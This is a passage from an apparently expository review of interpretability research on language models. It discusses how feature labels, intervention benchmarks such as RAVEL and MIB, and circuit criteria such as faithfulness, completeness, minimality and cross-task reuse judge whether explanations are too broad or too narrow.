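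Features that never fire in the available data have no input label, but they do have output labels. For 1,850 such features in Gemma-2, the researchers made up to 1,600 prompts per feature from its output labels and the words those labels were based on. At least one prompt activated 62 per cent of the features in the model's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), but only 9 per cent of those in the layers' internal neurons. Most successful prompts needed only one of those words after the marker that opens a text. One success in up to 1,600 attempts is a weak test, but it shows that the words a feature promotes can help find inputs that activate it.

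### Connecting the two ends

Good labels for a feature's triggers and its effects still leave open how the two are connected. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called DAFI to describe the triggers, the effects and the link between them. In their example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Separate labels would be "cats" for the triggers and "affection" for the effects, whereas DAFI would describe the feature as turning mentions of cats into affectionate language.

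DAFI's input test checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow. A language model writes prompts that fit the label and near misses that fall just outside it. If the feature doesn't fire on the fitting prompts, the label is too broad, and if it fires on the near misses, the label is too narrow. To pass, a label must be right about at least 80 per cent of each kind of prompt. When a feature fires on near misses, the agent's repair guide recommends adding exclusions to the label, which would further narrow a label that is already too narrow.

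The output test turns the feature up and records which words gain and lose score:

output score = (gains the label covers − losses the label covers) / total gains.

Suppose turning up the cat feature raises "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 2, and lowers "fierce" by 1. These invented numbers show how the score treats labels of different sizes.

| Label for the effect | Calculation | Output score |
|---|---|---|
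| the word "cute" | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| affectionate words | 5/5 | 1 |
| adjectives | (5 − 1)/5 | 0.8 |

An early version of the test counted only gains, so "adjectives" would have scored 1. Liu and colleagues added losses to the count because vague labels were getting high scores. The correction is partial, because a label's score does not drop when the label covers thousands of words that the feature does not affect. All three labels here would also pass, because the threshold is 0.5.

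Finally, a judge model rates the proposed link from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher passes. The agent revises whatever failed, for up to ten rounds. On 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2, 8 per cent of first drafts and 80 per cent of final versions passed all three tests.

| Layer | Fires on fitting prompts | Silent on near misses | Output score, first draft | Output score, final | Rating of the link, final | Passed all three |
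|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 3.9 | 84% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 0.31 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 74% |
| 12 | 95% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.66 | 3.9 | 74% |
| 18 | 90% | 91% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 3.9 | 78% |
| 24 | 94% | 94% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 4.3 | 90% |

Triggers are easiest to describe in layer 0, where features often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The link is clearest in layer 24, the layer nearest the output. The first drafts described effects much better in layer 24 than in layer 0, but revision almost removed that difference. This suggests the early features had describable effects that the first drafts missed. The pass rates are less informative, because each layer has only 50 features and the gap between 74 and 84 per cent is five features. The agent also revised its labels against the same tests that produced the final scores, so those scores are probably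 somewhat inflated.

A label can pass the input test perfectly and still be too narrow. In one case, the stored example texts for a feature in layer 18 mostly contained the English word "the". When the agent tried almost every word in the model's vocabulary, the strongest trigger it reported was "InThe", followed by "inthe" and then Italian words for "in the", such as "nei" and "nella". French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew forms also appeared. The label "Italian prepositional articles" then scored perfectly on both fitting prompts and near misses. The near misses can't have included "InThe", because the label excludes it even though it was the strongest trigger.

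For 215 features, the agent's descriptions of both triggers and effects passed. Liu and colleagues judged that the trigger and effect expressed the same concept in 29 per cent of these, and different but connected concepts in 64 per cent. For example, one feature fires on mentions of tourism and promotes places such as Malibu and Puglia. They found no connection in the other 7 per cent, which include a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

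The same concept is hard to distinguish from a related one. Two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on only 70 per cent of them. However, the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues points to the same conclusion, since fewer than half of its features had nearly the same label for input and output.

### Four scores for one label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, keep one label per feature and score it in four ways:

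- Clarity: do texts written from the label activate the feature more strongly than random texts do?
- Responsiveness: in existing text, is the feature more active on passages that contain the concept?
- Purity: do the feature's strong activations occur only on passages that contain the concept?
- Faithfulness: does changing the feature's activity make the model write about the concept more often?

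Clarity and Responsiveness both compare pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. If the text with the concept has the higher activation in a share p of pairs, the score is |2p − 1|. The score is 0 when p is one half, as expected by chance, and 1 when p is either 1 or 0. A label that is exactly backwards therefore gets the maximum score, as it did on the information ratios. Puri and colleagues allow this because a neuron can represent a concept by becoming less active.

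Disagreement between the scores can help identify whether a label is too broad or too narrow. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from this label failed to activate the feature, so Clarity was low. Responsiveness and Purity stayed high, presumably because the sampled passages about belts mostly used the idiom. Only Clarity, which is based on newly written text, revealed that the label was too broad. Another feature, labeled "each", also fired on many unrelated words, which lowered its Purity and showed that the label was too narrow.

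Faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of the model's continuations that mention the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the largest share at any strength tested. If mentions rise from 5 to 24 per cent of continuations, Faithfulness is 0.19/0.95, or 0.2. That is about the average for SAE features in Gemma-2 when the labels are based on activating texts.

| What the label is based on | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
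|---|---|---|---|---|
| activating texts (existing public labels) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| activating texts (the team's own labels) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| words the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better ordinary labels improved the three input scores but not Faithfulness. Labels based on promoted words improved Faithfulness but lowered Clarity somewhat. Average Clarity was 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.46 for one with 65,000. The team suspects that the larger SAE divides concepts too finely for the labelling model to describe them well.

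Single neurons scored only about 0.01 on Faithfulness. This fits the earlier failure to change GPT-2 XL's answers through one neuron, but the comparison with SAE features is uneven because the researchers multiplied a neuron's current activity, which does almost nothing if that activity is near zero. For an SAE feature, they started from the highest activity they had observed.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

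A feature can score well on Faithfulness even if intervening on it also changes much else in the output. Selectivity also requires that the intervention should change the target concept and leave others alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain part of a model's activity represents a city's continent. To test this, the researcher gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and sets that part to the value it has in a text about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia", but with the same swap the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL's Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as it should. Its Iso (isolation) score is the share of prompts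 about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

The benchmark uses only facts that the model gets right, so an intervention that did nothing would score 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso, or 50 overall. Several methods did worse than that on Llama 2:

| What the researchers swapped | Overall score, new entities | Overall score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
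| the whole activity at that point | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| directions trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| directions also trained to spare other attributes (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS, or distributed alignment search, adjusts a set of directions until swapping them has the intended effect. This training gave it an advantage over the SAE, which wasn't trained to separate these attributes. But DAS on its own was not very selective, and swapping a set of directions trained on continents also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. In general, swapping a larger part of the model's activity raised Cause and lowered Iso. A part can be too small to change the target, or so large that it also changes other attributes. Huang and colleagues don't mention proportionality, but the claim "this part carries the continent"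 would be too narrow if the same part also carries the time zone.

Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, remained hard to separate even with the extra training. This need not be a fault in the method. A country determines its continent, so if an intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan, "Asia" is the consistent answer for its continent. But RAVEL would count that answer as a failure of isolation. The researchers treat attributes that can't be separated as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

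A year later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, reused the questions about cities with newer models. Half the prompts asked about the target attribute, so doing nothing would again score about 50. These are the averages across the layers of Gemma-2:

| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
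| the whole activity at that point | 48 | 49 | 45 |
| SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| DAS directions | 75 | 57 | 62 |

SAE features were again no better than neurons, and for countries they were no better than doing nothing. Scores were higher in the best layers, where SAE features reached 72 for continents and 56 for countries. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a reference point for methods that train without knowing the target.

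*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB later improved on these baselines with non-linear methods. Very flexible recoding can match a network to almost any algorithm, so these gains are most informative when they carry over to new inputs.

### An intervention that creates its own route

DAS looks for directions that change the output when someone swaps them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. They explain how with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

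h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

A researcher can also swap along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5, so h₁ differs by 4 and h₂ does not differ. Swapping from the second input into the first adds half of that difference to each of the two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped h₃. The swap uses information about the input from the disconnected unit, h₁, to change the output through the dormant unit, h₂.

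Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should continue with "Mary", and it uses information about which name came first to do so. Earlier work had found that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little to this. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in those neurons, and another in the residual stream, along which a swap would make the model favour "John". They measured how much of the preference for "Mary" each swap removed, with 100 per cent meaning that the model had no preference left on average.

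| What the researchers swapped | In the neurons of layer 8 | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| everything at that point | −8% | 124% |
| the learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| only the disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

Swapping one direction in the neurons had a large effect, even though swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct preference. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which is what would happen if that part had been activating a dormant route. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Removing the disconnected part is therefore a useful check on any direction found by a search.

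Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-route interpretation in a 2024 reply, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues partly acknowledge an ambiguity, since the same layer could contain two parts that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. They find this implausible because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in a great many layers. They also concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where a suitable rotation of the hidden units makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activity from separate components.

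Tanyel and Ayvaz prove more generally that, for any division of a model's activity into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In layer 8, an effect of 47 per cent from swapping one direction and −8 per cent from swapping everything would imply that the rest contributes about −55 per cent.

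They also trace much of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They compared the two objectives just before the output in fourteen models, and also tested a changed objective inside the network. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore not enough to show that the direction carries the concept. The researcher also needs to know the effect of swapping the whole activity at the same point.

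### When the two tests agree and disagree

A label can fit both a feature's triggers and its effects, only one of them, or neither. The "adding" feature in this table is another that DAFI labelled.

| Fits the triggers? | Fits the effects? | Example | What it implies about breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | "masonry materials", for a feature that fires on building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" | one label is about the right size at both ends, for the cases tested |
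| yes | no | "progress", for the feature that promotes "whilst" and "enquiry" | the label may be the right size for the triggers, but the effects need their own |
| no | yes | "war", for the feature that fires on business competition | the label may be the right size for the effects, but it misses most triggers |
| no | no | a first draft that mixed "added" with words about supplements | the label needs revising, or the unit is the wrong size |

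Even a label that passes both tests may be too broad or too narrow if the tests were easy. A fair test of breadth needs two kinds of near misses: texts just outside the label that shouldn't activate the feature, and related words or facts that the intervention shouldn't change. Most studies of labels leave out the second kind, which tests selectivity.

If a label predicts when a feature fires but not what happens when a researcher intervenes on it, the feature may have a different effect from the one the label suggests, or other features could produce the same effect without it. Rewriting the label helps only in the first case. In the second, the researcher should intervene on the features together, because a claim that credits only one of them would be too narrow.

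If a label fits a feature's effects but not its observed activity, the intervention is in doubt, because the researcher may have pushed the feature far beyond its normal range or activated a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. If the effect also appears at ordinary strengths, and swapping the whole activity at that point moves the output the same way, the label is probably a good description of what the feature does.

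When a description fails both tests, the problem is often the label, since DAFI got most of its failed first drafts to pass by revising them. In the "adding" example, five rounds of revision narrowed the label to words for adding, in several languages, and the new label passed every test. But if every revision narrow enough to exclude the false cases also misses true ones, it makes more sense to change the unit than to keep rewriting the label.

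## Removing circuits and comparing tasks

A claim about a circuit usually lists components and names a task. The list may omit components that matter or include ones that don't, and the name may misdescribe what the components do. Researchers have mostly tested the list, by ablating components and measuring how well the model still performs the task.

### The usual criteria

The standard example is how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In outline, the circuit works like this:

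1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Other heads use this to turn later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

To run a circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contain three different names. These averages hold no information about which name appears twice, but they keep whatever all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore concerns why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John", not why it writes a name at all.

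Let F be the average amount by which the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one, M the whole model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues set out three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components, so the two stay alike when both lose the same components.
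- **Minimality:** for each component in the circuit, there is some set K of the others such that removing the component after K changes F(C) a lot.

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a model may have two ways of doing a task. In one paper's toy example, a model has two separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and gets the right answer if either one works. The last row of this table adds a circuit with a useless component.

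| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ only | yes | no | yes |
| C₁ and C₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| C₁, C₂ and an idle component | yes | yes | no |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing C₁ leaves it empty, while the model still has C₂. In the second circuit, C₂ counts as needed because the circuit depends entirely on it once C₁ is removed.

F was 3.56 in the whole model and 0.46 lower in the real circuit, which therefore achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. A smaller circuit that left out two of the seven types of head scored within 0.1 of the model, so a good faithfulness score does not show that a circuit includes every relevant head. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, from both the circuit and the model, the two still scored similarly. But when they searched for sets that would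 make the scores differ most, they found some whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) define completeness differently in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They build circuits from SAE features and measure how much of the model's performance remains when they remove the whole circuit. This is the earlier criterion with K set to the entire circuit. It is also close to what many papers call necessity, while sufficiency means that the circuit can do the task alone. When a small model had to choose between singular and plural verbs, removing a few features eliminated its performance, but removing neurons had the same effect only when hundreds were removed.

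### Omitting nothing relevant, including nothing irrelevant

Wang and colleagues don't mention proportionality, but completeness resembles proportionality's requirement to include what makes a difference, and minimality resembles its requirement to leave out what doesn't. The match is loose because the criteria apply to a list of parts, whereas the debate over Sophie is about how to describe a cause.

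Researchers can identify the right components of a circuit but describe their function too broadly. Since the circuit works by finding the repeated name, Wang and colleagues tested sentences in which both names are repeated, for instance by adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The model preferred "John", the wrong answer, 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences. "Finds the name that appears only once" is therefore a more proportionate description than "finds the indirect object", because it excludes the new sentences, on which the model makes far more errors.

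Minimality is also a weak requirement. A head meets it if it makes a difference when some set of other heads has been removed, much as a variable counts as a cause if some intervention on it would change the effect. All 26 heads passed, but some changed the score by only about 1 per cent.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use a stricter test. They remove one connection from a circuit and compare the effect with that of removing a connection they had added at random. By this test, every connection in the toy example's combined circuit would be unnecessary, because the other chain always makes up for the loss. The only circuit in the table that meets all three earlier criteria would therefore fail.

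Shi and colleagues also tested whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given example, and whether performance without the circuit is statistically independent of the model's normal performance. They applied all three tests to six published circuits. Two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The indirect object circuit failed all three, as did a "greater-than" circuit, which makes the model choose an end year later than the start year in sentences about wars and other events.

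Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either less faithful. By this standard, both circuits include more connections than they need. Some of the removable connections may belong to backups, though, which would make them redundant rather than irrelevant. Both circuits also matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they were much better than chance.

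Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension, and that some circuits cannot meet all three at once.

### Necessary for this task, or for every task

These criteria concern one task at a time. Suppose someone wants to know which part of a computer plays music. Unplugging the power supply stops the music, so the power supply is necessary for it. But it is just as necessary for email and spreadsheets, so citing it explains very little about music in particular. Unplugging the speakers also stops the music but leaves the spreadsheet working. Someone would have to test other tasks as well as music to discover that only the speakers are selective.

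Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison for circuits. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. Their procedure had four steps:

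1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit in the model by its estimated effect on the answer.
2. They took the top 10 per cent of units as the circuit for that example.
3. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits.
4. They set those units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they did the same with a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched in number and type.

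They ran this once with whole components as the units and once with single neurons. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks, the blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components and well over 200,000 neurons.

Intervening on every unit separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, then multiply the change in a unit's activity by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that unit. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, and RelP calculates it in a single pass with modified rules.

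Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 85 per cent. The second measure, which they call the specificity gap, is a measure of selectivity:

specificity gap = (accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy it loses from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits).

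If addition lost 60 points from ablating its own circuit and an average of 58 from ablating the others, the gap would be 2 points.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components recur across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. The few neurons that recur are much more selective. The EAP-IG component circuits would have passed a test of necessity, because removing them reduced accuracy more than removing the random controls did, by an average of 56 per cent of the model's normal accuracy.

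Li and Subramani repeated the ablations using average values instead of zeros, which leaves more of a component's general-purpose output intact. The gaps stayed small for components, at 1.6 and 6.9 points, and rose slightly for neurons, to 36.1 and 30.7.

### What the two measures depend on

The gaps for components are small because different tasks have largely the same circuits. On average, two tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared 56 per cent of the components that appeared in either.

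The 10 per cent quota makes this overlap almost inevitable in the two Gemma models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Each Gemma model has 26 MLP blocks. The quota allows about 24 components, and EAP-IG filled nearly all of it with MLP blocks. Removing almost every MLP block would probably ruin any task. In the Llama and Qwen models, the EAP-IG gap was also near zero, between −0.6 and 2.7 points, even though attention heads made up most of their circuits.

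RelP's gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and within about a point of zero in the other three. Removing RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than removing the random controls, so there was less of an effect for the gap to measure.

The quota affects reuse too. In Gemma 2 2B, it puts about 24,000 neurons into every example's circuit, whether or not that many matter. If only a few thousand matter, the rest could vary between examples and keep reuse low. But neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every quota from 1 to 30 per cent.

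Li and Subramani compared tasks in pairs, separately ablating the components that both circuits shared and those that only one had. The shared components usually mattered more, but addition was one of two exceptions. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. Some whole components are therefore fairly selective.

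The other exception was the indirect object task, where ablating the recurring neurons had no effect on accuracy. An experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between sentences. A list of features that recur across a task can therefore miss the ones that produce the answer.

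SAE features generally behaved much like neurons in that model. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons. Feature circuits achieved this similar selectivity with about a tenth as many components, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. However, they did not combine selectivity with high reuse, and SAEs with four times as many features did no better on the three tasks tested.

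The claim "these components do addition" often describes the components too narrowly, because they also do much else. Making the claim about neurons instead is more selective, but it omits most of the neurons with the largest estimated effects in any one sum.

### Shared parts as an explanation

Perhaps it is wrong to expect each task to have its own circuit. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that models may learn general operations and apply them to many tasks. If so, finding that tasks share a component is a discovery about how the model works.

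In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on the indirect object task and on a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy one of several candidates to the output. The repetition marks the name to avoid in the indirect object task and helps to find the colour to copy in the other.

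GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that four heads important in the indirect object task did nothing useful in this one. When they forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit, which shows that later heads respond to these four heads' signal in the new task as they do in the old one. The model might still be unable to solve the task alone, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong.

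Li and Subramani object that overlap alone can't show whether tasks share a method or just use a part that every task needs. They found overlapping circuits even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues' figure of 78 per cent, which counts only attention heads, because 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B were MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also point out that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small has essentially no heads in common with the indirect object circuit, so overlap isn't automatic. Ablating the 25 shared heads on unrelated tasks would be the most direct way to answer the objection, but they did not do this.

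If the heads share a method, "finds indirect objects" describes them too narrowly. "Selects one of several candidates in the text" covers both tasks, as "red" covers both scarlet and crimson. It also implies that removing the heads should impair other tasks that require such a selection, but not tasks that don't. Removing the power supply, by contrast, would stop everything the computer does.

| What ablating the component damages | Description of about the right size |
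|---|---|
| one task | the task |
| several tasks that share an operation | the operation |
| every task | a general function, which explains little about any one task |

Some overlaps seem to follow shared operations or formats. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for matching a verb to its subject across two kinds of intervening phrase overlapped a good deal with each other, but less with the circuit for simple sentences. Using RelP, Li and Subramani found especially similar circuits for their three multiple-choice tasks, although one was about coloured objects and two were about science. "Answers science questions" would be a poor name for a component that reads the options in any multiple-choice question.

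Three attention heads were common to all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of a text, which seems to have little to do with any task. Another attended to the digits in addition problems, the names in indirect object sentences and the truth values in logical expressions. This second head has a describable function, even though it performs it in every task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a philosophical reason for taking shared parts seriously. They consider unification, or explaining several phenomena by the same principles or parts, a virtue of explanations, and think circuit research neglects it. Their example is induction heads, which help explain many tasks. An explanation based on shared parts still has to include how the tasks differ, such as whether the repeated word marks the candidate to copy or the one to avoid.

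### Causes that have a backup

So far, a component has counted as important if removing it does damage. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses an example to explain why this test can fail. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks, and taking away either rock alone makes no difference to the outcome.

In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and each makes a third unit predict the name of a country. Suppose each neuron has activity 1 when it detects its kind of term and 0 otherwise, and the third unit's activity is their sum, capped at 1.

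| Neurons removed | Third unit, text with both kinds of term | Third unit, text with only geographical terms |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| geography | 1 | 0 |
| politics | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

With only the first kind of text, removing one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters. A researcher would have to remove both neurons together, or use more varied texts, to find out that they matter. Mueller also recommends turning components on when they are inactive, since either neuron could then produce the effect alone.

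As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in which several components of a large language model were active at once and each was sufficient for an effect. More often, each component adds something to the effect, so removing one visibly changes it. But researchers had confirmed cases of backup components, which take over only when the main ones are missing.

The best-known example comes from the indirect object circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the circuit's score fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads took over the copying. This result alone would make the name movers seem almost irrelevant. Wang and colleagues had identified them by another method, which changes only a head's direct effect on the output and prevents other heads from reacting.

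Backups can make a claim about a circuit too narrow, because a researcher who stops at the name movers will leave out the heads that back them up. They can also distort comparisons between tasks. If a task has good backups for its own circuit but not for the components it shares with other tasks, ablation will make that circuit look less selective than it is.

Mueller cautions against accepting a few missed causes to keep the search manageable, because the misses may not be random. Models may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation would then keep missing the same kinds.

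### Chains that don't carry through

Circuit diagrams also encourage the mistaken assumption that if component A affects B, and B affects the output, then A must affect the output. Mueller illustrates the error with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

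Let A be 1 if the boulder falls and B be 1 if the hiker ducks. Normally the hiker ducks if and only if the boulder falls, so B = A. Survival is C = 1 − A(1 − B), which is 0 only if the boulder falls and the hiker doesn't duck.

| Intervention | Boulder, A | Ducks, B | Survives, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stop the hiker from ducking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| remove the boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
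| remove the boulder and stop the hiker from ducking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, but changing A alone doesn't change C. The second and last rows show that the boulder makes a difference to survival only when the hiker can't duck. Testing combinations would therefore reveal this kind of cause as well as backups, but 26 heads have about 67 million combinations, so researchers can try only a few.

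Anyone who assumes that every component in a causal chain affects the output will credit early components with effects they don't have. But keeping only the components with a measurable effect on the output can leave out the steps that explain how a later component works.

Mueller found a gap in one of Marks and colleagues' circuits, for a small model continuing a numbered list. The circuit included a feature for succession (the next item in a series) but nothing that led up to it. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activity as the effect and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The succession feature responded mainly to numbers, so the label "succession" was too broad.

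The new circuit also contained features that fire inside numbered citations, probably because the sample happened to include many such citations. Keeping every such local influence would soon make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller suggests using more varied texts, so that components that matter only because of a quirk in the sample drop out.

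## How far a verdict depends on the test

Mueller's method might have produced a different circuit if the texts had contained fewer citations. A result can also depend on which interventions the researcher makes and how freely they may match parts of the network to parts of the explanation.

### Stability

A causal claim that is proportional under one set of background conditions can fail under another, in which case it is unstable. For example, Sophie might peck at every red target in daylight but only at scarlet ones under a dim lamp.

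| Claim | In daylight | Under a dim lamp |
|---|---|---|
| red targets make her peck | right size | too broad |
| scarlet targets make her peck | too narrow | right size |

In daylight, "red" is the more proportional claim. But "scarlet" is the more stable one, because scarlet targets make her peck in either light.

New inputs can test a claim's proportionality or its stability, depending on what the claim is about. In a claim about what makes a feature fire, the text is the cause, so a failure on new text means the feature's label is too broad or too narrow for the wider range of text. If the claim is instead that a component makes the model refuse requests, the prompt is a background condition, and a failure on new prompts means the relation between the component and refusal is unstable.

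Joshi and colleagues cite several failures of the second kind, including model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt and a circuit that proved brittle on new kinds of input. They suggest using the theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal effect measured in one population should hold in another. They consider it still a research question whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will carry over to.

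### Counting the explanations that pass

Even with the inputs fixed, many explanations may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

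- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible part of the network by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activity.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from a formula for XOR, looked for neurons to match its intermediate steps, and kept the matches that correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention.

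The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search found 159 perfect matches, although it was limited to two formulas.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first search, and under 2 per cent had exactly one by the second. The circuit counts are too low, because in these larger experiments the team tried only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

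Some of these explanations conflict less than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when only one is 1, and least active when both are 1. If the researcher counts activity above 0.321 as 1, the neuron computes "neither". If the threshold is −0.003, it computes "not both". One circuit has 24 readings, and this choice splits them into two groups of 12. The two readings of the neuron conflict only because the method treats every neuron as a yes-or-no gate, and describing its activity as "how many inputs are on" would cover both.

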